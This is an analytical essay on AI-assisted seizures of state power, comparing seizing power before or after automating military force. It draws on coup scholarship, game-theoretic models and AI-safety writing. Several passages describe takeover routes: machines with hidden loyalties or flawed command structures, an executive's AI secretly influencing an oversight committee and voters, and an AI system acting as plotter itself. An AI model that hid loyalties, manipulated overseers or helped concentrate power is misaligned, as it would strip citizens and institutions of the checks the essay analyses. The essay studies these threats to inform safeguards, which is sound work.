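# Seizing power before or after automating force: two orders for an AI-assisted power grab

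## What the two orders are and which people a seizure of power needs

An AI-assisted power grab is an illegal seizure of state power in which AI systems do some of the work that people once had to do. Suppose a president commands an army of ordinary soldiers and wants to rule without a legislature or courts in the way. The president can use the soldiers to take power this year and replace them with machines later, or wait until the army has machines that can patrol streets and make arrests, and only then break the law. Either way, machines end up protecting the ruler. But the order determines whom the ruler has to rely on before that point, and so who has a chance to refuse.

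In the seize-first order, people take power with existing human forces and replace those forces with machines afterwards. In the automate-first order, they build automated force, or gain control of it, before taking power. Automated force here means armed or policing machines that act without a human carrying out each order. A drone whose pilot fires every shot doesn't qualify, because the pilot can refuse. Such machines would replace enforcers, the soldiers, police and security officers who carry out a ruler's coercive orders.

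A coup is an illegal, overt seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually with military backing. Powell and Thyne (2011) reached a similar definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing 14 earlier studies. Their definition requires the perpetrators to belong to the state apparatus, which rules out popular revolutions and foreign invasions, but they don't have to be soldiers. Civilians in government often start a coup alone, and the military then decides whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia tried this in 1962 and failed because he couldn't win support throughout the armed forces.

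Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally removes the limits on his or her own power. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) describes the usual method as coercively interfering with another branch of government or closing it. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, also counts refusing to concede a lost election as a self-coup. Self-coups matter a good deal here because the person best placed to order an army to automate is often already in charge of it.

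Even a leader who already holds office needs help to seize power. Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that when a president steps outside the constitution, the president's orders have no legal force, and legislatures and courts won't comply with them voluntarily. The president may also have no personal means of coercion. So the president needs co-conspirators, such as generals, police chiefs, party leaders, friendly judges or civilian groups.

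### The old claim that nobody rules alone

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the few govern the many so easily when the many are stronger. He answered that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion", meaning people's belief that the government serves the general advantage and their beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. He thought this was true of the harshest governments as well as the freest. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his own guards, the Mamluks or the praetorians, "like men, by their opinion".

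Hume thought fear was only a secondary reason why people obey tyrants. A tyrant can do little with his own strength and needs other people to do the rest, so anyone who fears him is relying on a guess about what those people will do, or what Hume called "the presumed opinion of others". He argued similarly that the hope of favours can bind particular people to a ruler only once they expect him to have favours to give. Both arguments anticipate the modern idea of a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on that idea, as a review in Australian Outlook explains.

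Hume's argument about fear assumes that one man can overpower only a few others by his own strength, which Hume thought too obvious to defend. But if a man had ten thousand armed machines that obeyed only him, people could fear him without forming any view about what others would do.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) identified this exception in *Reflections on Violence*, an essay she later expanded into the book *On Violence*. She distinguishes power from violence, which most writers had treated as the same thing. Power, in her sense, comes from people acting together and always needs numbers, while violence depends on implements and can, up to a point, manage without numbers. A government nearly always has better weapons than its opponents, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours during the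 Hungarian Revolution. In her reading of the French crisis of 1968, President de Gaulle could not simply order the army to support him, so he left Paris to see General Massu and won its support by making concessions.

Arendt concluded that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. She thought only robot soldiers could overturn the advantage that power has over violence, because they "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might permit "one man with a pushbutton at his disposal" to destroy anyone he pleased. The passage appears in the book with small changes of wording, as the quotation in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) confirms.

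It is easy to make Arendt's argument more comforting than it is. She did not think that unarmed people can always defeat armed ones. In a head-on clash, she wrote, violence can always destroy power, and Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. Brave crowds are no protection if the enforcers keep shooting. The check she described works through the people who hold the weapons, and those are the people robot soldiers would replace. (She was too quick about the date. Early in the essay she repeats, without any sign of doubt, a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".)

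Roger Berkowitz, commenting on the passage for the Hannah Arendt Center, notes that people still have to build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because a programmer or an electrician can justify going to work under a violent government far more easily than a secret policeman can. That seems plausible, but Berkowitz offers no evidence for it, and a ruler might find a few hundred specialists harder to replace than the same number of riflemen. His point at least implies that automation changes which people a ruler depends on before it frees the ruler from depending on anyone.

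*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, restates the old claim in a modern form. People who grabbed power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, but advanced AI could do that work instead. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse its help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Neither Hume nor Arendt considered a replacement for the soldier that might itself refuse. Arendt's pushbutton works only if the machines have what writers on this subject call singular loyalty, which means that an AI system obeys one person or small group rather than the law or an institution. Whether machines have it depends on who builds them and on whose instructions.

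### Active help, acquiescence and the four stages

Hume's guards have to march for their ruler, while his subjects only have to put up with him. A seizure of power likewise needs active help from some people, who must do things such as carry out an arrest order, and acquiescence from others, who must not resist or countermand it. A captain who detains the head of the legislature gives active help. A colonel in another city who hears the news and keeps his troops in barracks acquiesces, and the plotters may need him as much as they need the captain.

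It matters whether a ruler needs active help or only acquiescence, because active help is easier to withhold. A soldier can withhold it by staying put, calling in sick, or carrying out an order so slowly that it no longer matters. This is still risky, since disobedience can get a soldier shot. But to withdraw acquiescence, the same soldier has to act, possibly against armed colleagues. Hesitation therefore hurts a ruler who needs active help and benefits one who needs only acquiescence. Ordinary work can count as either. A clerk who processes the new government's payroll may feel that he is doing nothing, but if the government would fail without the payroll, he is giving active help that he could withdraw by striking.

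A seizure of power has four stages: preparation, the seizure itself, consolidation and settled rule. The table shows whose cooperation each order requires at each stage, assuming the plan goes as intended.

| Stage | Seize-first order | Automate-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | **Active help:** a small circle of officers and officials. **Acquiescence:** colleagues who notice something and keep quiet. | **Active help:** the engineers, manufacturers, procurement staff and commanders who build and field the machines, many of them unaware of any plot. **Acquiescence:** legislators, auditors and rival officers who could block the programme or attach conditions to it. |
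| Days of the seizure | **Active help:** enforcers who make arrests and guard buildings; officials who pass on orders. **Acquiescence:** the rest of the armed forces, and the public. | **Active help:** the few people who direct the machines and keep them running. **Acquiescence:** any human units that could still fight or disable the machines, and the public. |
| Consolidation | **Active help:** police, judges and administrators across the country; engineers who begin to build replacements. **Acquiescence:** enforcers who can see the replacements coming; elites, the public and foreign governments. | **Active help:** officials and workers whose jobs machines can't yet do. **Acquiescence:** elites, the public and foreign governments. |
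| Settled rule | **Active help:** technicians, and anyone whom machines have not replaced. **Acquiescence:** the population. | The same. |

Preparation ends when the attempt becomes visible. Powell and Thyne count only overt coup attempts and leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the dataset misses cases where enough people refuse during preparation to prevent an attempt. This gap matters for the automate-first order, which needs most of its active help during preparation.

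The days of the seizure run from the first open move until the new rulers hold power with some security. Powell and Thyne, like many scholars before them, call a coup successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. They admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it classifies clear cases correctly, such as the failed Soviet coup of 1991, whose plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

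A government that has held power for a week is still far from controlling the country. The Council on Foreign Relations advises officials judging whether a takeover will last to ask whether the security forces are united, whether elites and the public support it, and what neighbouring states are doing. It lists Haiti's 1991 coup as reversed, although the officers behind it governed for about three years, and Myanmar's 2021 coup as contested. This stage is difficult for a ruler who seizes power before automating force, because the new government needs its enforcers every day, all over the country, while it builds the machines that will replace them. Enforcers who realise this have a motive to defect, which means refusing orders, deserting or changing sides.

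Under settled rule, the ruler's position has become routine, and most people obey because most others do. Arendt noted that some utterly impotent governments have lasted for long periods because nobody happened to test them. At this stage, acquiescence can do much to keep a ruler in power, with or without robots. The two orders also converge here, because once machines have replaced the enforcers, the ruler's daily needs are much the same whether the machines arrived before or after the seizure.

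### Cases between the two orders

Few real governments would follow either order exactly. The simplest way to place a case on the range between them is to ask whether the attempt would collapse if the human enforcers refused to act during the days of the seizure. The case belongs at the seize-first end if it certainly would, and at the automate-first end if their refusal would make no difference.

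An army might automate for ordinary military reasons, without anyone plotting a coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours expects (or at least hopes) that militaries will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but warns that competition between great powers could rush them. Years later, a leader might take office, find that the machines obey whoever holds that office, and use them to seize power. The research organisation Forethought, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), suspects that many would-be usurpers are opportunists of this sort. Such a leader has followed the automate-first order without planning to. The engineers and procurement officers gave their help years earlier, to a lawful programme with a public purpose, when there was no conspiracy to refuse to join. Anyone who wanted to prevent the seizure at that stage would have had to object to the design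 of the command system.

A seizure could also begin when the forces are only partly automated. 80,000 Hours observes that a small force may be enough for a coup, because a few battalions have sometimes taken power after persuading the others not to intervene. If machines could do the work of those few battalions, the plotters would need hardly any active help from soldiers, though they would still need all the remaining human units to stay out of the way. Partial automation moves a country only part of the way along the range, and how far depends on what the remaining units could do if they chose to fight.

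The steps might also alternate. A president could use existing police and compliant officials to weaken the courts, take advantage of the weaker courts to automate part of the police, and then use the automated part to close the legislature. Some of these steps might be legal. Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish self-coups, which are illegal, from slower executive overreach through decrees, friendly majorities and emergency powers, and they note that such overreach can create the conditions for a self-coup. A police officer who lived through this sequence would face several small requests, years apart, and each time fewer colleagues would remain whose refusal could matter.

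## What writers on AI-assisted coups argue about the order

Nobody has yet taken over a country with an automated army, so people who write about the possibility reason from what future machines might do, from the history of ordinary coups, or from invented scenarios that they check for flaws. Some of their arguments are good, but the probabilities that a few writers attach to them are guesses.

The writers disagree about the order largely because they disagree about what a plotter would find hardest to get. If the hardest thing to get is obedient force, the plotter has to automate force before seizing power. Presidents have a head start if the hardest thing to get is a position whose orders people already follow, because they hold one. The head of an AI company has neither soldiers nor public office, and in the most detailed scenario about such a person, the plotter uses neither a human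 army nor an automated one.

### Machines first

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the main case for the automate-first order in April 2025, in their report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought. They start from the fact that established democracies hardly ever see a military coup. Soldiers in these countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A president who wanted to use them against the legislature would have to win over people who think the order is a crime and assume their colleagues do too. A machine would not refuse the order unless someone designed it to. If armies replace soldiers with machines that obey one person, that person can attempt a coup without any human support.

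The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the three wrote. They envision systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. Like 80,000 Hours, they expect competition to overcome armies' caution. They think millions of AI systems doing research would speed up military technology, and that officials in a hurry could easily dismiss talk of coups as speculation.

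Forethought describes four routes from there to a coup:

- **Flawed command structure:** the machines follow one person's orders even when those orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty:** the machines appear to serve the army but really serve someone outside the chain of command.
- **Hacking:** an attacker with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else takes over or disables machines that the army already uses.
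- **Secret build-out:** a small group quickly builds an automated force of its own.

Only the secret build-out could work if the state had never deployed military AI. The other three depend on a government decision to put autonomous machines into service, and a government can rarely make a decision that big without legislators, suppliers and officers finding out.

A flawed command structure can arise without a plot. In one of the report's short scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. This is easy to overlook because the military AI of 2025 only followed instructions, and its human operators handled questions of legality. A robot that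 could refuse an order its commander calls lawful would be new, and officers might not trust its judgement.

Davidson and his co-authors think that the army might not have to automate completely either. A few battalions have carried out coups in the past, so control of part of the forces might be enough. But it isn't clear that this precedent applies to robots. When a human battalion joins a coup, other soldiers learn something about what soldiers are willing to do, and they may stay in barracks because they think everyone else is joining. Seeing a president send in robots wouldn't tell them what other soldiers are willing to do. They might still stay in barracks because they fear the robots, but a small robot force might not be frightening enough.

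Davidson refined the argument in August 2025, in an interview on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He thought that obedient military AI could be enough by itself, because the strategy would be obvious and a president who had it wouldn't need a brilliant adviser. He was much less sure that exclusive access to very strong AI would be enough for a president without obedient machines in the army. Such a president would most likely use the AI to work out how to get those machines. Otherwise the plotters would have to count on superintelligent AI to design powerful weapons and make them quickly in a few automated factories, an idea that Davidson called "sci-fi-esque".

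The coup he describes is rather quiet. A president with loyal machines has good reason to use as little force as possible, since it helps if people still see the government as legitimate. So the president starts to ignore the courts and the legislature. Machines disperse protesters, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Officials who won't go along lose their jobs or go to jail, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop the president. Soldiers may never face a single order that they could refuse together.

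People could stop this coup mainly while it is being prepared. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether an admiral might turn the robots under his command against the president. Davidson thought the people who buy the machines and set up their software were more likely to be able to do something like that. Forethought's proposed safeguards would also give other people some control over the machines. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general would need their cooperation to move a large force. Large groups of machines could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, the report suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving domestic insurrections to the human army.

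Davidson and his co-authors admit that a leader on the way to power might remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that no single person could remove all of them, and that the rest might deny an opportunist the chance to seize power.

The weakest step in the argument is from an army that has such machines to an army that lets one person control them. The report itself predicts a good deal of scrutiny of military AI and pressure to make it follow the law. In its scenario about the civil service, a popular president overcomes hostile media and resigning officials, and judges under pressure let the plan go ahead. Such a president has already overcome much of the usual restraint on presidents. The report also says that AI may have helped the leader remove some of those restraints before the robots arrive. In that case, the automate-first argument depends on a partial seizure of power that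 came before the automation.

### Using the forces a leader already has

The case for seizing first starts from that earlier concentration of power. In almost every state, one identifiable person commands the army, the police and the intelligence services, and the people below have strong reasons to make sure that person's orders are carried out. Anyone else who wanted that much force would have to build it, which would take years, and the government would probably notice. Even foreign conquerors have tended to take over existing institutions. The Americans governed Japan after 1945 through its emperor and civil servants, but in Iraq in 2003 they broke up the existing state and chaos followed.

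A leader who goes this way can get far if others merely acquiesce. If it is unclear whether each decree is illegal, most officers will let it pass rather than take a serious personal risk for a small chance of stopping it. Courts are slow and often defer to the executive on national security, so a judge may find an action unlawful only after it has become irreversible.

Very fast progress in AI could make this easier. It would look like an emergency, and in emergencies people expect the executive to act. An election in two years would also be less of a threat to a president who expects AI to determine who holds power before then. The president might also fear the AI itself, or what rivals and foreign governments could do with it, and come to see leaving office as dangerous.

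Some of the necessary tools may already exist. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare expect fast-moving AI threats to push presidents towards emergency powers. They also think AI could act as the president's proxy at every level of the executive branch, so that decisions far down the hierarchy reflect the president's preferences. In their view, many of these trends are achievable with existing systems. In 2026, after President Trump used export-control powers to take Anthropic's Fable model off the market, a commentator at Nonzero argued that a president with such authority could use the strongest AI for repression and keep it from rival centres of power. The episode shows that a president can interfere with an AI company abruptly and on disputed legal grounds, but not that soldiers would help close a legislature.

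Forethought also describes a route without military AI, which it calls conventional coups and backsliding. A leader might use AI for political strategy and propaganda or to find weak points in a constitution. Loyal AI in government offices could take on surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents, and the process might end in a self-coup. Davidson added on AXRP that a would-be autocrat usually has to justify each step to the people who will carry it out and find an ideology they can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen steps. If AI simply did the work, the autocrat would not need such an ideology.

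AI would matter most after the seizure. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run. The soldiers couldn't run the country without those people, but Davidson thinks a ruler with good enough AI might be able to replace them. Forethought applies the same reasoning to the ruler's allies. Someone who took power with human help could later replace even their closest allies with loyal AI. If the allies believed this, they would have a strong reason not to help, though ambitious people sometimes assume they will be spared.

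But this argument has a gap. Doubtful decrees can take a leader a long way, but eventually somebody has to bar the doors of the legislature or arrest a judge, and nobody will mistake that for routine administration. Human enforcers can refuse, and the leader has no machines to send in their place. Davidson says an American president would find it extremely hard to get active help from the armed forces in a self-coup. If the leader waits until machines can do the job, the plan becomes an automate-first plan, even if the leader has already weakened the courts. Much of the seize-first argument's persuasiveness comes from its account of how a leader could gradually prepare to take power, but a leader could prepare the same way under an automate-first plan.

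The argument also leaves open how long the ruler would have to rely on human enforcers after the seizure. If factories could produce capable robots within months, the ruler might be able to keep power until then by bluffing and giving the enforcers back pay. If it took ten years, enforcers who expected to be replaced would have that long to defect, though bringing down the new government would probably take more defectors than stopping the seizure would have.

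### Influence first

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which imagines a different course. Kastner makes his story concrete by borrowing dates from *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of extremely fast AI progress. His main character runs a fictional company called OpenBrain.

According to Kastner, the story assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, but that checking which goals a system really has is much harder. It also assumes that one company in one country is far ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive wants power and takes the chance when it comes. Kastner sees a tension between the assumptions about goals, since it would be odd if developers could instil a goal but not verify it. He adds that they may well not learn to instil goals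 reliably.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI systems don't take over for themselves first, the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. They would go higher if they counted small groups as well as individuals. The guesses cover every way a chief executive might become dictator, so the particular story Kastner tells must be less likely. The tenfold spread within one team also suggests there is little evidence to go on.

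In the story, the executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he arranges for the company's AI to serve him before that can happen. By the time the government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, the AI is already loyal to him. It influences the committee without the members' knowledge, and the committee lobbies for a single national project. The President then uses emergency production law to hand the rival companies' computers to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies suspect the executive and get permission to have their own AI examine his, but they find nothing, and officials attribute their complaints to envy.

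By late 2028 his AI is used throughout the economy and government. It writes his speeches, favours good news about him on social media, and gives his rivals slightly worse help than it gives him. An ally wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He replaces the other advisers one by one, until the President is a figurehead and foreign governments negotiate with him first. Congress still exists, and nothing has happened that Powell and Thyne would count as a coup.

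An earlier draft included a military coup. Kastner removed it because he decided that an AI able to direct robots well enough to defeat the human army could probably find a subtler way to take power. The published version adds that a military coup might cause needless turmoil and resistance, even with a superintelligence behind it. The armed forces have let the executive's AI help develop their autonomous weapons, and he could probably turn those weapons on the state if he had to, though he never does. Readers who doubt that influence alone could take him so far may wonder what he would have done if someone had refused to cooperate.

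Many people get a chance to stop him. Early in the story, a few employees give him access he shouldn't have because he says he is secretly investigating spies. They actively help him without knowing what the access is for, and a policy requiring several people to approve it might have stopped him then. Later, the oversight committee could switch to another company's AI, the armed forces could keep theirs separate, and voters could choose someone else. As the story goes on, acting takes more courage, and people have less evidence to act on.

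Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent all this, and more easily than it could prevent AI from acquiring goals nobody intended. He recommends early transparency rules, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the leading companies, including the chief executive.

The story relies heavily on influence. Other ambitious people are competing for the same positions with their own money and organisations, and people who start to lose a political fight usually look for the reason. It seems doubtful that slightly better speeches and a slightly friendlier news feed could make a businessman the ruler of a superpower before anyone objected effectively. Kastner tentatively replies that the AI would need only the political skill of the best humans, provided it also knew what each important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. He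 also stresses that the executive starts out rich and famous. That makes the first few steps believable, but the rest depend on an ability that no persuasion experiment has tested on anything like this scale.

The 2026 essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* gives another reason for doubt. The national security services exist to look for hidden and long-term threats and to get the president to act on them. According to the essay, roughly this happened when people began to make claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, and the government intervened immediately and forcefully, if capriciously. Unlike the events in Kastner's story, this one really happened, and it suggests that governments notice powerful AI earlier than the story requires. But people were discussing Mythos's abilities openly, and a hidden plan would be harder to notice.

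The executive also faces a danger, because from the outside an AI that serves him looks just like one that is using him and will get rid of him later. Kastner hopes this might deter people. Filan put a similar point to Davidson on AXRP, but Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company that has tested its AI and decided to sell it to the public has already accepted some risk that its goals are wrong, and that making the AI loyal to the executive need not add much to that risk. He granted that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than is prudent, and that worry about its goals could hold the plotter back.

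### Presidents, generals and company executives

A head of state can follow either order or mix them. In AXRP, Davidson pointed to another advantage a president has, the ability to do almost everything openly. A president who demands obedient military robots can say that the military is supposed to obey its commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to divide control over the armed forces, but its writers didn't have robot armies in mind, and he can't be confident that its text would make a personally loyal one illegal. Because the president would be acting openly, the people who could stop the plan would mostly know about it. Legislators could refuse the money and officers could object to the command system, but they would be opposing someone with a lawful office and a plausible argument. In autocracies, the leader has won many of these fights before the robots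 arrive, which is why Davidson considers the risk in China and Russia very large.

A general is in nearly the reverse position. Generals can seize power with human soldiers, and many have, but they can't easily automate first, because someone else approves the budget and decides whose orders the machines will follow. If the machines obey only the head of state, a general loses the means to stage or stop a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project sends combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals can't intervene because they no longer command the machines. A general who feared this would have to object while the machines were still on order, when others could easily dismiss the objection as resistance to new technology.

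Company executives have no soldiers, and in the past this has kept them from seizing power themselves. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to take over a country. The weapons needed soldiers to operate them, the soldiers were committed to the law, and several suppliers would have had to conspire. When an American fruit company wanted a change of government in a poor country, it arranged a military coup. AI could remove the need for soldiers if weapons came to operate themselves, and the need for suppliers to conspire if one company's AI designed all the weapons.

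The executive would also start with first use of the strongest AI, which a president would have to fight for. But since the executive has no right to command the army, the whole plan has to stay secret for years, and a new testing method might expose it long after the fact. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different systems, built with the help of contractors and checked by security officers who are already looking for Chinese interference. An executive might be unable to control all of these systems from one company. A single honest auditor could also end the executive's plan, while a president who loses an argument with an auditor can try again the next year. This may be why Kastner's executive ends up ruling through a president.

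Davidson put the overall risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached this estimate by supposing that two of the necessary steps each had a probability of about 40%, which would give 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher because a president and a company offer separate routes to a coup.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson proposed that institutions adopt AI that follows the law and the organisation's own rules, rather than one person's commands, and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such AI could refuse to help with a power grab, whether by a president or an executive. On AXRP, Filan objected that the law is often unclear and that some good things began illegally, including the United States. Davidson had no settled answer to whether an automated army should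 stop California if it declared independence with wide public support. He thought that whoever automates an army has to choose an answer anyway, because the machines will do something in such a crisis, and their designers will have determined what years earlier, perhaps without noticing.

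## Formal models of who must cooperate, and when

The two orders need different numbers of people to cooperate at different times, and simple arithmetic shows how much that can matter. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument and are not estimates.

Suppose a leader tries to take power with human enforcers, and 200 people must each carry out an order. If each complies with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 comply is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If machines do most of the work and only 20 people must comply, the chance that all of them do rises to about 67%, with each person's probability of complying unchanged.

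Machines take a long time to build, though, and somebody might expose the plan in the meantime. Suppose each person who knows the plan's purpose has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it each month. The chance that 500 such people all keep the secret for 24 months is about e^−6, or 0.2%. With 20 people it is about e^−0.24, or 79%. The table combines the two risks for a few imagined plans.

| Imagined plan | Nobody exposes it | Everyone complies on the day | Both |
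|---|---|---|---|
| Seize first: 20 people know for 3 months, 200 must act | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| Automate first: 500 know for 24 months, 20 must act | 0.2% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Automate first: 20 know for 24 months, 20 must act | 79% | 67% | 53% |
| Automate first in the open: no secret to expose, 20 must act | 100% | 67% | 67% |

A leader who automates force before seizing power faces the main danger during preparation rather than on the day of action. Whether the leader gains by this depends almost entirely on how many people know what the machines are for. An engineer who builds patrol robots under a public contract may know everything about them except that purpose, and so have nothing to expose. The secrecy calculation doesn't apply to a president who openly demands obedient machines, as Davidson imagined, because a whistleblower could add little to what the public already knows.

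*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, describes another way to keep the number of people who know a plot's purpose small. Governments know so little about what companies do with their unreleased systems that a small group with access to them could work quickly and in secret. The primer's list of possible plotters includes people with privileged access to the AI system, people who gain access illicitly, and the system itself. If the AI were the plotter, there might be no human who knew the plot's purpose.

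The 2% figure for the human seizure depends heavily on its assumptions. If each person complies with probability 0.999 instead of 0.98, all 200 comply about 82% of the time. Few plans need every person, either. If the plan can tolerate ten refusals among the 200, the chance that enough people comply that day is more than 99%, even at the original 0.98. The most doubtful assumption is that people decide separately. If all 200 responded to the same event in the same way, the chance that all of them complied would be 98%, the same as for one person.

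### Singh's coordination game

People caught in a coup base their decisions on what they expect others to do. A captain who hears that a general has surrounded the palace wants to know which side the other captains will take, because he could be shot for ending up on the losing one. For this reason, Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* treats coups as coordination games.

According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh's formal version is the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The table shows a military version with made-up payoffs. Colonel A would like the coup to succeed and Colonel B would like the government to survive, but both would hate to fight each other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

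| | B joins the coup | B stays with the government |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A stays with the government | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only his own. This game has two stable equilibria, one where both colonels join and one where both stay. (In a third, both choose at random with particular odds, but any small shift in expectations upsets it.) If both have joined, B is unhappy but won't leave, because leaving alone would cut his payoff from 1 to 0.

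The payoffs also determine how sure each colonel must be that the other will join. If B thinks A will join with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* to him and staying is worth 2(1 − *p*), so he joins once *p* is above two thirds. A joins once he thinks B's chance of joining is above one third. B's politics make him harder to recruit, but the plotters can recruit him without changing his politics if they convince him that A will probably join.

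Singh's interviews in Ghana fit this picture. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They tried to join the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers. This also helps explain why coups are seldom very bloody, and why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh's account suggests that announcing that the army has already joined would work better there than a speech about justice, because the claim becomes true if enough officers believe it.

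On AXRP, Davidson gave another example from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them everyone present has agreed to the coup. In fact, only some have agreed, while others have been vague or are hearing about it for the first time. Nobody objects, because each commander thinks the claim might be true, and the silence convinces the others. In this way, a tenth of an army can defeat the majority who prefer the government, as long as those who prefer it don't know they are the majority.

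Critics have found cases where beliefs about the winner weren't enough. Orbach points to the plot against Hitler in July 1944, when the conspirators kept assuring other officers that the whole army was with them. Both sides thought soldiers wouldn't follow a coup while Hitler lived, so the assurances stopped working once news of his survival spread. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win, but then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion. Ideology mattered in both cases because it shaped what officers could believe about each other. This seems to me to amend Singh's theory more than refute it.

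The Strategy Bridge discusses a case that is harder for Singh's theory to explain. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages and discouraged senior officers from resisting, until loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Singh counts this as support, but loyalty seems to explain the outcome better. His detailed cases also come from only two countries, with seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union.

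For a leader who seizes power before automating force, the number of willing enforcers therefore matters less than the simple count suggested. If two hundred people would each obey when they expected the others to, they may all obey or all refuse. The leader needs enough active help to make success look likely, and the rest of the army goes along because its members are unsure what the others will do.

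Military AI systems could acquiesce to a coup even without any uncertainty. Filan suggested to Davidson that a coup would be harder if these systems had varied loyalties, as people do. Davidson answered that a plotter wouldn't need all of them. If 10% were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could present everyone with a fait accompli.

The resemblance to the human tenth is a little misleading, because passive soldiers can change their minds when a president appears on television or when one regiment starts to resist. If designers have told machines to stay out of domestic disputes, they will do so whatever anyone broadcasts. That rule is a safeguard if every machine follows it. But if a plotter has exempted a tenth of them, the rule prevents the rest from stopping the plot, leaving only whatever human army remains to resist it.

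### Why coups succeed about half the time

Singh's game has two stable equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. Economists often remove this kind of ambiguity with a global game, in which each player has a slightly different impression of the situation. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) built a global game of coups that researchers can fit to historical data.

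In their model, a regime's strength is the share of potential participants needed to topple it. Nobody knows this share exactly, so each person forms a private impression of it and joins the coup if the regime looks weak enough. People who join a successful coup gain *b*, and people who join a failed one lose 1.

When private impressions are very accurate, a person on the borderline between joining and staying out still can't tell whether most others think the regime slightly weaker or slightly stronger than it seems to this person, so every level of participation seems equally likely. If toppling the regime requires a share *s* of people to join, the borderline person therefore gives the coup a 1 − *s* chance of success. Joining and staying out are equally good for this person when *b*(1 − *s*) = *s*, so *s* = *b*/(1 + *b*). Coups succeed against regimes weaker than this and fail against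 stronger ones. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, people can topple a regime that requires up to half of them to join. If the gain is three times the loss, they can topple one that requires up to three quarters.

This leaves one equilibrium only if private impressions are accurate enough compared with the information everyone shares. When the private impressions are too vague, the model can have several equilibria again. That fits Singh's emphasis on the radio, because a broadcast gives every officer the same information and a reason to think the others have heard it too.

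There isn't much reason to trust the exact threshold. Baker and colleagues cite one laboratory study that found only limited support for the way these models pick an equilibrium, and another in which people seemed to reason only a few steps ahead about what others would do. Their model also gives every participant the same weight, which is unrealistic for an army. But it is hard to dispute that people will risk more against a stronger regime if the reward is bigger.

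Baker and colleagues also note that coup attempts have become rarer, while the share that succeed has stayed roughly the same. If governments had simply become better at defeating coups, we would expect that share to have fallen.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters start a coup as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk. If they would gain *G* by winning and lose *L* by failing, they should move once that chance reaches *L*/(*L* + *G*), which is one half when the gain and the loss are equal. When a government makes itself harder to overthrow, plotters wait longer and many never reach this threshold, so there are fewer attempts, but those who do move still have about even odds.

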